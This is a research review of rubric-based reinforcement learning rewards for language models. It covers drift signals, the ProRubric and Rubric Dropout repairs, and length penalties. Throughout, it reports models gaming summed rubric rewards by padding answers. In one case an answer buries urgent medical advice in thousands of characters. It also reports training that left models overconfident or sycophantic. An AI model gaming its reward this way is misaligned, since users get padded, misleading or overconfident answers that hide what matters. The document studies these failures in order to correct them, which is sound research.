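Checking every saved version with three of the best available models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a sign of drift that they could measure without an outside judge. Their "self-internalization gap" measures how differently the model writes when it can see the rubric.

For each of 300 test prompts, they put the rubric into the model's instructions and had it write 10 answers. They then calculated how probable the same model found each answer with the rubric in view and with only the user's question:

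gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it.

The gap is normally negative because the model was given the rubric when it wrote the answers. A gap of −0.4 means that hiding the rubric reduces a typical token's probability to 67% of what it was. If training teaches the model to write such answers without the rubric, the gap moves towards zero.

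This only works if the answers written with the rubric stay good throughout training. In the weak judge's medical run, the outside judges gave those answers between 75% and 83% of the rubric weight at every version checked. Without the rubric, the same model never earned more than 38%. The untrained model scored 75% when it could see the criteria, partly because many of the criteria state the fact the answer should contain.

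In all four runs, the gap rose and fell with the outside judges' score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and came closest to zero within 100 training steps of that score's peak. Under the weak judges, the gap stopped closing or widened again partway through training. The training reward kept rising, so someone watching only the reward would have seen no reason to stop. Length growth alone can't explain the changes in the gap, because answers grew most in the runs where it stopped closing.

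The signal worked for larger models too. In the medical runs that used the weak judge, it picked the best step exactly for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models and was 75 steps early for the 32-billion one. On the outside judges' 100-point scale, the versions it picked scored at most 0.13 points below the best. The versions with the highest training reward scored 0.45 to 1.81 points below the best, so stopping at the right time helped only a little.

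The gap can't be used to find faults in the rubric, because it only measures how closely the model's answers meet the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, so a developer relying on it would have kept the final version. That version's answers were nearly three times as long as the base model's, and the outside judges, working without the rubric, preferred the base model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

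## Two repairs to rubric rewards

Two papers from August and September 2026 try to repair the rubric reward itself. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to adding up criteria and changes how the judge's verdicts combine into a score. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the sum but leave out a random part of the rubric at every training step. Both groups trained small Qwen3 models on medical prompts from RubricHub, the collection that Mahmoud and colleagues had used.

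### A long answer to five words

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives each medical model two scores. Rubric coverage is the usual HealthBench score, which uses a separate rubric for each question. Appropriateness is based on a smaller set of criteria that physicians agreed on for judging whether the answer gets the main decision right for this person. Training did not use the physicians' criteria. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers for both scores. On criteria like the physicians', it agrees with physicians almost as well as they agree with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect), though it does worse on complex responses.

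Training Qwen3-4B on the ordinary sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, averaged over three training runs.

One HealthBench user typed only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion requires suitably urgent advice, without a referral so wordy that it distracts the parent from seeking care. The other requires the model to ask for the information it needs, such as the baby's age, or to say what to do in each likely situation. In another answer, the model wrote 2,165 characters before telling the user to call 911.

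### Why a sum favours easy criteria

Let pᵢ be the chance that the model meets criterion i, and wᵢ the criterion's weight. If all the weights are positive, the expected reward under a sum is

(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ) / total weight.

Raising pᵢ by ten percentage points adds the same amount to the reward whether that takes clinical reasoning or one stock sentence. If deciding that a patient needs an emergency room and reminding them to drink fluids have equal weights, the model gains as much from the reminder, which it can already write. It can miss the decision and make up the points on other criteria. The paper calls this compensation, and presents it as an argument about what the reward encourages, not a proof of what training will produce.

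To check the argument before training anything, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions and recorded how the reward changed, in points out of 100. The last two columns show rewards that group the criteria.

| Edit to the answer | Sum | Same criteria, grouped | Grouped and rewritten (ProRubric) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
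| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

If the effects are additive, removing an answer's key advice and adding one medical term raises its summed score by 6.4 points. Including a dangerous, unnecessary test does not lower the score because no criterion forbids it.

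Grouping removes most of the reward for naming things, but it barely increases the penalty for leaving out the key advice. This may be because the untrained model's answers complete so few groups that they have little credit to lose. The test is stronger evidence that a summed score rewards padding than that grouping protects the critical decision.

### Criteria that must hold together

The proposed repair, ProRubric, has a language model sort each rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and ordering tests. This happens once, before training. The reward becomes

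sum of [group weight × (1 if every criterion in the group holds, otherwise 0)] / total weight,

where a group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights.

Suppose a rubric has eight equal criteria in two groups of four. One group contains a difficult triage decision, which the model gets right 10% of the time, and three easy reminders, each of which it gives 90% of the time. If the reward is a sum, going from never meeting a criterion to always meeting it adds 1/8, or 0.125, for any of the eight. With grouping, it adds half the total reward multiplied by the chance that the other three criteria in the group are met, assuming the criteria are independent. That is 0.5 × 0.9³ = 0.36 for the triage decision and 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.04 for a reminder, so the model gains nine times as much from learning the triage decision as from learning a reminder.

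Grouping can enforce only what the criteria mention, so ProRubric rewrites each group as a short paragraph ending in a failure clause. The clause names something that makes an answer fail the whole group, however good the rest is. One training prompt comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and its 32 criteria become four groups. The emergency group fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent, and the group on possible causes fails if the answer gives a definite diagnosis.

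Some failure clauses still require more text. In the same rubric, the group on clear communication fails if the answer ends without a summary of the safety message. A model can also keep adding material to complete more groups, because the group scores are still added together. When the researchers added relevant but unrequested material in 35 medical cases, the reward rose by 41.4 points under the sum and 48.8 under ProRubric.

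### What brought appropriateness back

The researchers also changed one thing at a time to find out what had caused the fall.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, with critical criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
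| Sum, with one general criterion added | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Sum, with a strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, with a moderate KL penalty | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

Shortening the answers by 42% recovered 1.1 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost in training. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 points, about a third. ProRubric recovered 10.8 points and also had higher coverage than training on the sum, but appropriateness was still 17 points below the untrained model's. With the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness was 62.5 before training, 29.5 after training on the sum and 45.8 after training with ProRubric.

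The paper concludes that length is not the cause, but its evidence is weaker than it looks because the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. Appropriateness was 48 or higher in the two runs whose answers stayed under 5,000 characters. Those runs also used a KL penalty, which limits every kind of change, so they don't show that length was responsible either. The researchers say the strong penalty worked only by stopping the model from learning. The moderate penalty with ProRubric looks like a reasonable compromise, since it kept about half of ProRubric's gain in coverage and lost only six points of appropriateness.

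Adding one criterion to the ordinary sum also helped. It required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, and it recovered 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping. The researchers do not count it as part of their repair because it is nearly the same as what the physicians' criteria check. That is a fair reason to be cautious about the size of the gain, but a developer who wanted appropriate answers could still add the criterion.

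The benefit of grouping does not seem to come from strictness. In medicine, asking the judge for one overall score from the full list did as well as ProRubric, and so did giving each group partial credit. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) also blame the sum. They tested a stricter rule that gave a criterion no credit if another one it depended on had failed. On 500 HealthBench questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.6 with this rule and 56.7 with the plain sum. It scored 62.9 when they only reduced the dependent criterion's credit, according to how likely the prerequisite was to have failed. The strict rule may have done worse because it lets a judge's mistake about one criterion remove credit for several others.

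Other groups have also changed the sum. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, set the whole reward to zero when an answer about an image fails an essential criterion. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, show that when the judge grades by degree, equal weights don't give criteria equal influence, because a criterion moves the total further if the judge scores it more emphatically. Evening out these differences made the rankings less accurate, so they cap each criterion's effect instead.

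Ordinary fine-tuning did better than any reinforcement learning run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate about 26,000 answers released with RubricHub, each the best of six by rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and the model's HealthBench score was level with ProRubric's. Choosing the best of six optimises only mildly for the rubric score, so such a score can be useful for selecting answers even when training against it for 300 steps does harm. Imitation made some other results worse, including a 12-point drop on a hard science examination for the 8B model.

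### Medicine, science, dialogue and writing

The damage from the sum varied greatly by subject. The researchers trained a separate model for each of four subjects. Two judges, who did not see a rubric, compared each model's answers with the untrained model's. The percentages below leave out ties and comparisons in which a judge's choice changed with the order of the answers. The last two columns give the change in appropriateness, measured by four criteria that apply to any subject.

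| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers untrained model to sum | GPT-5.6 Luna prefers untrained model to sum | Appropriateness after sum | Appropriateness after ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% | +16.0 | +24.3 |

On writing tasks, both judges almost always preferred the model trained on the sum, and its appropriateness also rose. So adding up criteria does not always make answers worse. The paper does not explain the improvement. Extra material may be more useful to people writing stories and reports, or the model may have worked it into the text instead of adding it at the end.

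In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 comparisons. GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the untrained model in 151 and the trained one in 15, with no clear verdict in the rest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did detect the padding when it judged criteria one at a time. The trained answers it had preferred almost never passed the criterion on unnecessary or repeated material, while 35 to 42% of the untrained answers did. In its overall judgments, it evidently gave more weight to the extra completeness than to the added length. A student who wants a survey of a field might do the same. Coverage on ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions, rose from 51.8 to 62.9 with training. ProRubric's coverage was slightly lower, at 61.1.

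The rubrics may explain part of the difference between subjects. In medicine, naming an item without analysis earned about a third as much reward as adding substantial material. In science it earned nothing, because the criteria require things like deriving a threshold energy, not just mentioning it. A science model has to add real content to gain reward, though this still makes its answers less focused. But the science rubrics had far fewer criteria, about 7.5 per question compared with 27 to 32 elsewhere, and four subjects are too few to tell whether the task or the rubric causes the difference.

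The measured effect of ProRubric's repair also depends on the judge. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model over ProRubric in 33% of decided comparisons, while GPT-5.6 Luna chose the untrained model in 80%.

### Leaving criteria out at random

Yang and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, start from a different problem, which is that a fixed rubric rewards the same things at every training step and many of its criteria are generic. A model that learns to open every answer with a neat bulleted summary can satisfy a criterion like "well-organized" on thousands of prompts, whatever the summary contains. Shan and Shao similarly describe rubric exploitation as overfitting to one version of a rubric when several would have been plausible.

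To measure the problem, Yang and colleagues had two judges grade the model on new questions every 20 training steps. GPT-4o-mini was the judge used in training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much, served as an outside check. For Qwen3-8B in medicine, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. Strictness alone can't explain this difference, because a stricter judge would have given lower scores throughout.

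Their repair leaves out a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each step, always keeping at least three. With m equal to 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that goes, and s equal to 1 if the answer meets it, the reward is

sum of (m × w × s) / sum of (m × w).

The set of ones and zeros is called a mask. All 16 answers to a prompt get the same mask, because GRPO trains the model by comparing them. Suppose two identical answers explain that a virus causes most coughs but list no warning signs. If the judge graded the first only on the virus and the second only on warning signs, they would score 1 and 0, and training would both encourage and discourage the same text. A shared mask also gives every answer the same denominator, which cancels when GRPO standardises the rewards within the group.

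Before that standardisation, dropout shrinks every answer's lead over the group by the same factor on average across masks, but some leads vary more than others. One answer might lead by 10 points on a single criterion, and another by one point on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of staying, both answers lead by 5 points on average. The first lead is either 10 or 0, so its standard deviation is 5, while the second lead's is about 1.6. An improvement that depends on one criterion therefore gives a noisier training signal than a broad one. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

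The table gives the stronger judge's best score during training, followed by its average over steps 400 to 600.

| Model and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 → 28.2 | 30.9 → 29.2 | 31.5 → 30.1 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 → 23.2 | 28.0 → 23.9 | 28.8 → 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 → 16.3 | 20.1 → 18.0 | 19.8 → 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 → 50.4 | 69.4 → 56.8 | 69.8 → 57.4 |
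| 4B, science | 63.2 → 41.6 | 62.6 → 47.0 | 63.4 → 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 → 34.4 | 53.6 → 36.8 | 52.3 → 37.8 |

Dropping criteria helped most with the 8B model on the science test. At step 600, the model scored about 53% with half the criteria dropped and 46% with none dropped. But even with dropout, its score had fallen 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout.

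Dropout slows the decline but does little to improve the model at its best. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have given a score of 67.5%, ten points above the average late in the run with dropout. Dropout is most useful to developers who can't afford an outside judge to tell them when to stop, though the warning signal that Mahmoud and colleagues take from the model's own probabilities might tell them more cheaply.

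The medical gains are also small enough to be luck. Nearly every setting had a single run. The exception, the 4B medical model with half the criteria dropped, averaged 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in another, compared with 23.2 in the run without dropout. The science gains are more convincing because they appeared at all three model sizes and both dropout rates.

At step 600, the improvements were mostly in substance. With half the criteria dropped, the 8B science model met 55.9% of the criteria that asked for a comparison, up from 41.9%. The medical model met 44.0% of the criteria on using context, up from 31.3%, while results on the communication criteria hardly changed. Late in the ordinary science run, every answer reached the length limit, and most consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Models trained with dropout gave more varied answers, but Yang and colleagues do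 not say how long those answers were.

Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left. Near-duplicates are another problem, because if three criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which raised the late average by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain was for the 4B medical model, but in an earlier pair of runs with that model, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher than block dropout.

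### Whether the two explanations conflict

Dropout changes which criteria count at a given step, but over many steps the model is still rewarded for the sum of its points across all of them. In one of Yang and colleagues' medical prompts, the user asks only for the age range in which children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One of the 16 criteria rewards a brief, direct answer, but others reward a separate section on the upper age limit and a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors. Leaving each criterion out half the time doesn't change the balance between them, so the longer answer still scores higher.

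If the sum were the only problem, dropout should not have helped. It did help by Yang and colleagues' measure, but that measure also adds up criteria, though it uses a stronger judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the equivalent score rose during training, and the damage appeared only on the physicians' criteria. A model trained with dropout could do well with the stronger judge and still bury the advice to call an ambulance. Nobody has scored the dropout models on the physicians' criteria.

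The two kinds of damage also seem to appear at different times. When the researchers repeated the medical training on the sum, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps. Scores from Yang and colleagues' stronger judge improved until about step 240. The training settings differ, so the step counts are not strictly comparable, but such an early loss is unlikely to be the late decline that dropout slows.

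The two explanations are compatible, since neither experiment rules out the other's cause. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* lists the judge among the things that did not matter, but it changed only the judge that scored the finished models. Every reinforcement learning run on rubric scores used the same training judge. On 27.5% of the physicians' criteria before training, and on about 45% afterwards, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed the answer while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not. This suggests that the trained model had also learned to satisfy that family of judges. Yang and colleagues tried no reward other than a sum. Mahmoud and colleagues had found both problems in the same kind of training, where a stronger judge reduced the wrongly credited criteria but did not stop the answers from getting worse overall.

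A judge that gives undeserved credit can undermine either repair. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted everything that satisfied it, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. Dropping criteria at random does not correct such mistakes. Grouping criteria may even cause more of them, because the judge has to give one verdict on a paragraph of requirements. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the most common error was already crediting an answer that meets only some parts of a criterion.

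Combining the repairs would not be simple either. A rubric of 30 criteria can lose half of them and still cover most of what matters, but ProRubric's rubric for the car accident has only four groups, and dropping two at random would leave out the emergency group half the time.

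## A length penalty that made a model overconfident

A developer who only wants shorter answers can subtract a fixed amount of reward for every token. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested such a penalty on a small chat model. The answers got shorter, but the model got more quiz questions wrong and stated slightly more confidence in its answers. The researchers call this bias substitution, meaning that after a correction stops the reward from favouring one trait, training moves the model towards another.

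### Twelve training runs

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters. Lamparth and colleagues trained it with GRPO for 600 steps, comparing four answers to each prompt. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the recent reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested, supplied the scores. The reward was

reward model's score − λ × number of tokens / 100.

The researchers set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four times at each value with different random seeds. At λ = 8, cutting 50 tokens from an answer is worth 4 points.

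They then asked each model 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, requesting an answer and the probability that it was right. They also asked 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU to check for a general loss of ability. To test sycophancy, they asked the model whether it was sure and counted how often it abandoned a correct answer.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
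|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

At λ = 8, the model was 84% confident on average and right 41% of the time. The gap between confidence and accuracy was 43 points, compared with 24 without a penalty. It grew mainly because accuracy fell by 15 points, while stated confidence rose by four instead of falling too. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

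The four runs at λ = 8 varied a good deal, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52% for TriviaQA accuracy. At λ = 4, the changes in confidence and accuracy were small enough to be due to chance.

The runs without the length penalty (λ = 0) used the same base model, reward model, prompts and number of steps as the runs with it, but their accuracy and confidence did not change during training. Since only the penalty differed, it caused the change in the other runs. The comparison rules out reinforcement learning alone as the cause, which was a plausible explanation because earlier work had linked RLHF to more assertive answers.

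There was little extra length to correct in these runs. Training without a penalty added only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because the researchers cut answers off at 256. The lighter penalty brought answers back to about their original length, and clear harm appeared only when answers became shorter than the base model's. The researchers did not compare the quality of the chat answers, so readers might still have preferred the shorter ones.

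### Why a length penalty could raise confidence

Reward models tend to give lower scores to answers that express doubt. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of answers and found that all five of their reward models preferred a wrong answer without the phrase to the same answer with it. When they hedged the correct answers instead, the reward models' accuracy at picking them fell by an average of 22.6%.

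A hedge also adds tokens. If it adds ten, the penalty at λ = 8 subtracts another 0.8 points, so a hedged answer loses reward twice. The penalty also reduces the reward gained by adding material. More of the remaining difference in reward among four answers to the same prompt can then come from traits that need few words and still raise the reward, such as a confident tone or agreement with the user.

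Lamparth and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. They suggest checking whether the reward model scores confident answers higher when comparing answers of the same length from the trained policy. The explanation accounts better for the small rise in confidence than for the large fall in accuracy, since a model can stop hedging without changing its answers. Accuracy may have fallen because the penalised model refused more questions, which would count as errors. The researchers consider this unlikely but did not measure refusals.

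### Five possible outcomes

A simple model in the paper's appendix shows how the effect of a correction depends on the base model. Suppose that the reward pays one point for each unit of length, confidence and quality, and that readers want only quality. All three traits are normally distributed in the base model's answers, with a standard deviation of 1. As in Shapira and colleagues' analysis of sycophancy, training moves each trait according to its covariance with the reward. If the developer stops paying for length, every other trait therefore changes by

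−k × (its correlation with length in the base model's answers),

where k is the strength of optimisation. The table uses k = 1 and assumes that confidence and quality are uncorrelated.

| Outcome | Correlation of confidence with length | Correlation of quality with length | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Success with a side effect | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
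| Harmful substitution | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| No effect on quality or confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A length penalty works when most long answers are padded, but it overcorrects when the long answers are the ones with useful facts. Harmful substitution occurs when long answers contain both hedges and a little useful detail, so the penalty makes answers more confident and slightly worse. If length is unrelated to these traits, the penalty only makes answers shorter.

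In this model, the reward for confidence stays the same when the reward for length is removed. Rewarding length had also encouraged hedged answers, and removing that reward ends this side effect. Lamparth and colleagues describe optimisation pressure as moving from length to confidence, which does not happen here.

Their definition of substitution covers a change in either direction in any trait that readers do not value for its own sake, as long as quality does not improve. A length correction that made a model less sycophantic and left quality unchanged would therefore count as substitution. The GRPO result counts as substitution rather than overcorrection only because stated confidence rose by four points, and the drop in accuracy is equally bad under either label.

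### Why a fixed sample of answers is not enough

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, for instance by counting how often it ranks the better of two answers higher. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such score is always enough to distinguish between success, success with a side effect, harmful substitution and overcorrection.

The proof uses one reward model, one correction and one fixed sample in which length, confidence and quality are uncorrelated. Four developers use the corrected reward to train four different base models, whose answers have the correlations in the first four rows of the table, and they get four different outcomes. (The paper's own example uses slightly different numbers.) But the fixed sample has the same answers and rewards for all four developers, so any score computed from it is also the same. Knowing the true quality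 of every answer in the sample would not help, because the sample contains no information about which base model a developer will train.

Tests that only compare rankings also fail to detect changes in the scale of the rewards. If a correction halves every reward, the order of the answers and the ranking accuracy stay the same, but a policy trained with a fixed KL penalty behaves as if the penalty had doubled.

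The choice of sample can even reverse a correction. In one of the paper's simulations, the curve of reward against length turns upward at both ends. A straight line fitted to a sample of typical answers has a slope of 1.0, so subtracting it removes a bonus for length. A line fitted to a sample of unusually short answers has a slope of −1.4, so subtracting it adds a bonus for length. Quality falls by 0.10 with the first correction and rises by 0.14 with the second.

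The theorem shows that fixed tests can fail but not how often, so they may still be useful. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models, in which accuracy on a fixed benchmark correlated at 0.75 with results under best-of-n selection and at 0.61 with results under reinforcement learning. The proof also applies only when the sample differs from the base model's own answers. A developer who samples those answers can estimate what the trained policy would write by giving each answer a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. The estimate becomes unreliable if training favours answers so rare that the sample hardly contains them.

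### What is enough

According to the sufficiency result, a developer can identify the outcome by training one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected one, then comparing their answers. The comparison has to cover true quality and every unwanted trait that might have changed. This follows almost directly from how the researchers define the outcomes. The result helps developers know what to measure, but measuring true quality is still difficult.

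Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy together with correctness, using best-of-n selection or a short training run. They also recommend testing at least two base models from different families and using a judge that does not share the reward's criteria. Passing such a test shows only that none of the measured traits replaced the corrected one.

If quality falls, a developer can try removing a quarter, half or three quarters of the measured preference for length. If one of these partial corrections beats the original reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction is probably removing something useful.

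Another option is to correct for several traits at once. Fein and colleagues removed a reward model's bias against hedging the same way they removed its response to length, by deleting a direction from its internal activity. This method did not work for sycophancy.

### Two published length corrections

Lamparth and colleagues next compared Fein and colleagues' length correction with one that Huang and colleagues published in 2025. Huang's method draws a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from every score. Each point on the curve gives most weight to answers of similar length, as *CoLD* (2025) explains.

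A small chat model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each of five reward models selected the answer it scored highest, with and without the corrections. On AlpacaEval, subtracting the curve reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts together. But selecting the best of 64 answers only requires comparing answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the average size of the correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116.

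Suppose that reward rises by 3 points per 100 words across the whole collection, largely because some questions get both longer answers and higher scores. Among answers to the same question, it rises by only 1 point per 100 words. Subtracting 3 points per 100 words would then make reward fall by 2 points per 100 words among those answers, and the reward model would start favoring short ones.

The table gives the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt. The win rates compare answers chosen with each correction to those chosen without one, and include AlpacaEval's own length adjustment.

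| Reward model | Uncorrected | Direction removed | Curve subtracted | Win rate, direction removed | Win rate, curve subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | +0.168 | +0.005 | +0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | +0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | +0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
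| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | +0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

Removing the direction worked better for four of the five reward models, but with AllenAI-Llama-8B it lost more often than the curve did. Fein and colleagues had found that the method reduced recent reward models' bias against padded correct answers in fixed pairs of mathematics answers. When AllenAI-Llama-8B had to choose among 64 mathematics answers, the method changed its accuracy only from 71.5% to 71.3%.

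Lamparth and Fein developed the better-performing method themselves, so the comparison is not entirely neutral. They also ran Huang's method at a standard strength without tuning it for each reward model, although Huang's own implementation does the same. Most differences in win rate are small. The test did not measure confidence or sycophancy, so where answers got worse, it cannot show whether substitution or overcorrection was the cause.

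### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting preference-based rewards and found none with enough evidence to establish a clean success. In five of them, including two whose methods Lamparth and colleagues had retested, quality fell in at least one setting. In another of the five, Park and colleagues added a length penalty to a method that trains directly on preference pairs. At one setting, the win rate for summaries fell from about 56% to about 45%. Park and colleagues had called the difference statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant.

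Twelve more works reported better answers after optimisation but did not measure enough other traits to rule out a side effect. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of the optimised model's answers. None of the 30 measured confidence in those answers.

The twelve methods with better results may have worked as their developers hoped, even though this hasn't been proven. But the survey shows that researchers have rarely looked for the kind of damage that appeared in the GRPO runs.

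### Answers that take the user's side are shorter

Lamparth and colleagues found that longer answers tended to be less sycophantic, so a length penalty may not reduce sycophancy, even though length and agreement both rise in many of the cases of drift. They used the data that Cheng and colleagues had released with their *Science* paper, which include posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They kept only the posts whose writers Reddit users had judged to be at fault, along with 14,375 answers from eight models.

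Answers that endorsed the author's behaviour were on average 124.5 characters shorter (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0) than those that did not, after the researchers allowed for differences between models and between posts. This is possibly because telling people they were wrong requires more explanation.

The result depends on how the researchers measured sycophancy. One measure was a language model's label for whether each answer endorsed the behaviour. The other was a one-word verdict that the models gave separately on each post, and it had no reliable link with the length of the full answer. The two measures agreed on only 72.1% of answers.

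Other studies that the paper cites differ on whether sycophancy and length increase together. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warmer, which made them more sycophantic and shortened their answers from 877 to 734 characters. Beigi and colleagues found that a policy trained to exploit a reward model's preference for long answers also became more sycophantic, and that one trained to exploit a preference for sycophantic answers also wrote longer ones.

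If the Reddit pattern holds more widely, a penalty on length could favour answers that take the user's side. The GRPO runs did not show this. The penalised models abandoned correct answers slightly more often than the unpenalised ones, but the difference was not significant. That test measured whether a model gives in on a fact, which may have little to do with whether it endorses someone's conduct.

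### How far one small model supports a general claim

The harmful result comes from a single base model, reward model and set of prompts. The experiment used four seeds, so one unlucky run is unlikely to explain the result, but it did not include larger models, which may retain their knowledge better under the same penalty.

Another study provides some support. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Miao and colleagues applied the same kind of penalty to three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, with a different reward model. Quality still declined late in training, and the models became too ready to refuse. Miao and colleagues gave only examples of the refusals and did not compare how often models trained without the penalty refused.

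Other ways of discouraging length may do less damage. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that rescales rewards within each group of answers kept the length at 1,178 tokens and raised the model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat test, from 77.2 to 92.8. This is evidence that controlling length need not reduce quality, but the chat score does not measure whether the model became more confident when it was wrong.

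For questions with a checkable answer, a developer can apply the penalty only to correct answers. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes one such reward, from Arora and Zanette. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns

1 − α × σ((length − mean length) / standard deviation),

where σ is the logistic function, and the mean and standard deviation come from correct answers to the same question. With α = 0.5, a correct answer of average length earns 0.75, and one that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.63. No saving in length can make up for a mistake. Under the fixed penalty at λ = 8, by contrast, a wrong answer that is 50 tokens shorter than a correct one starts with a lead of 4 points.

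Such a reward cannot be used for open-ended advice, because no program can check the answer. HealthBench's length-adjusted score similarly penalizes extra text, so developers who tune models to it would have good reason to check whether their models still express doubt when they should.
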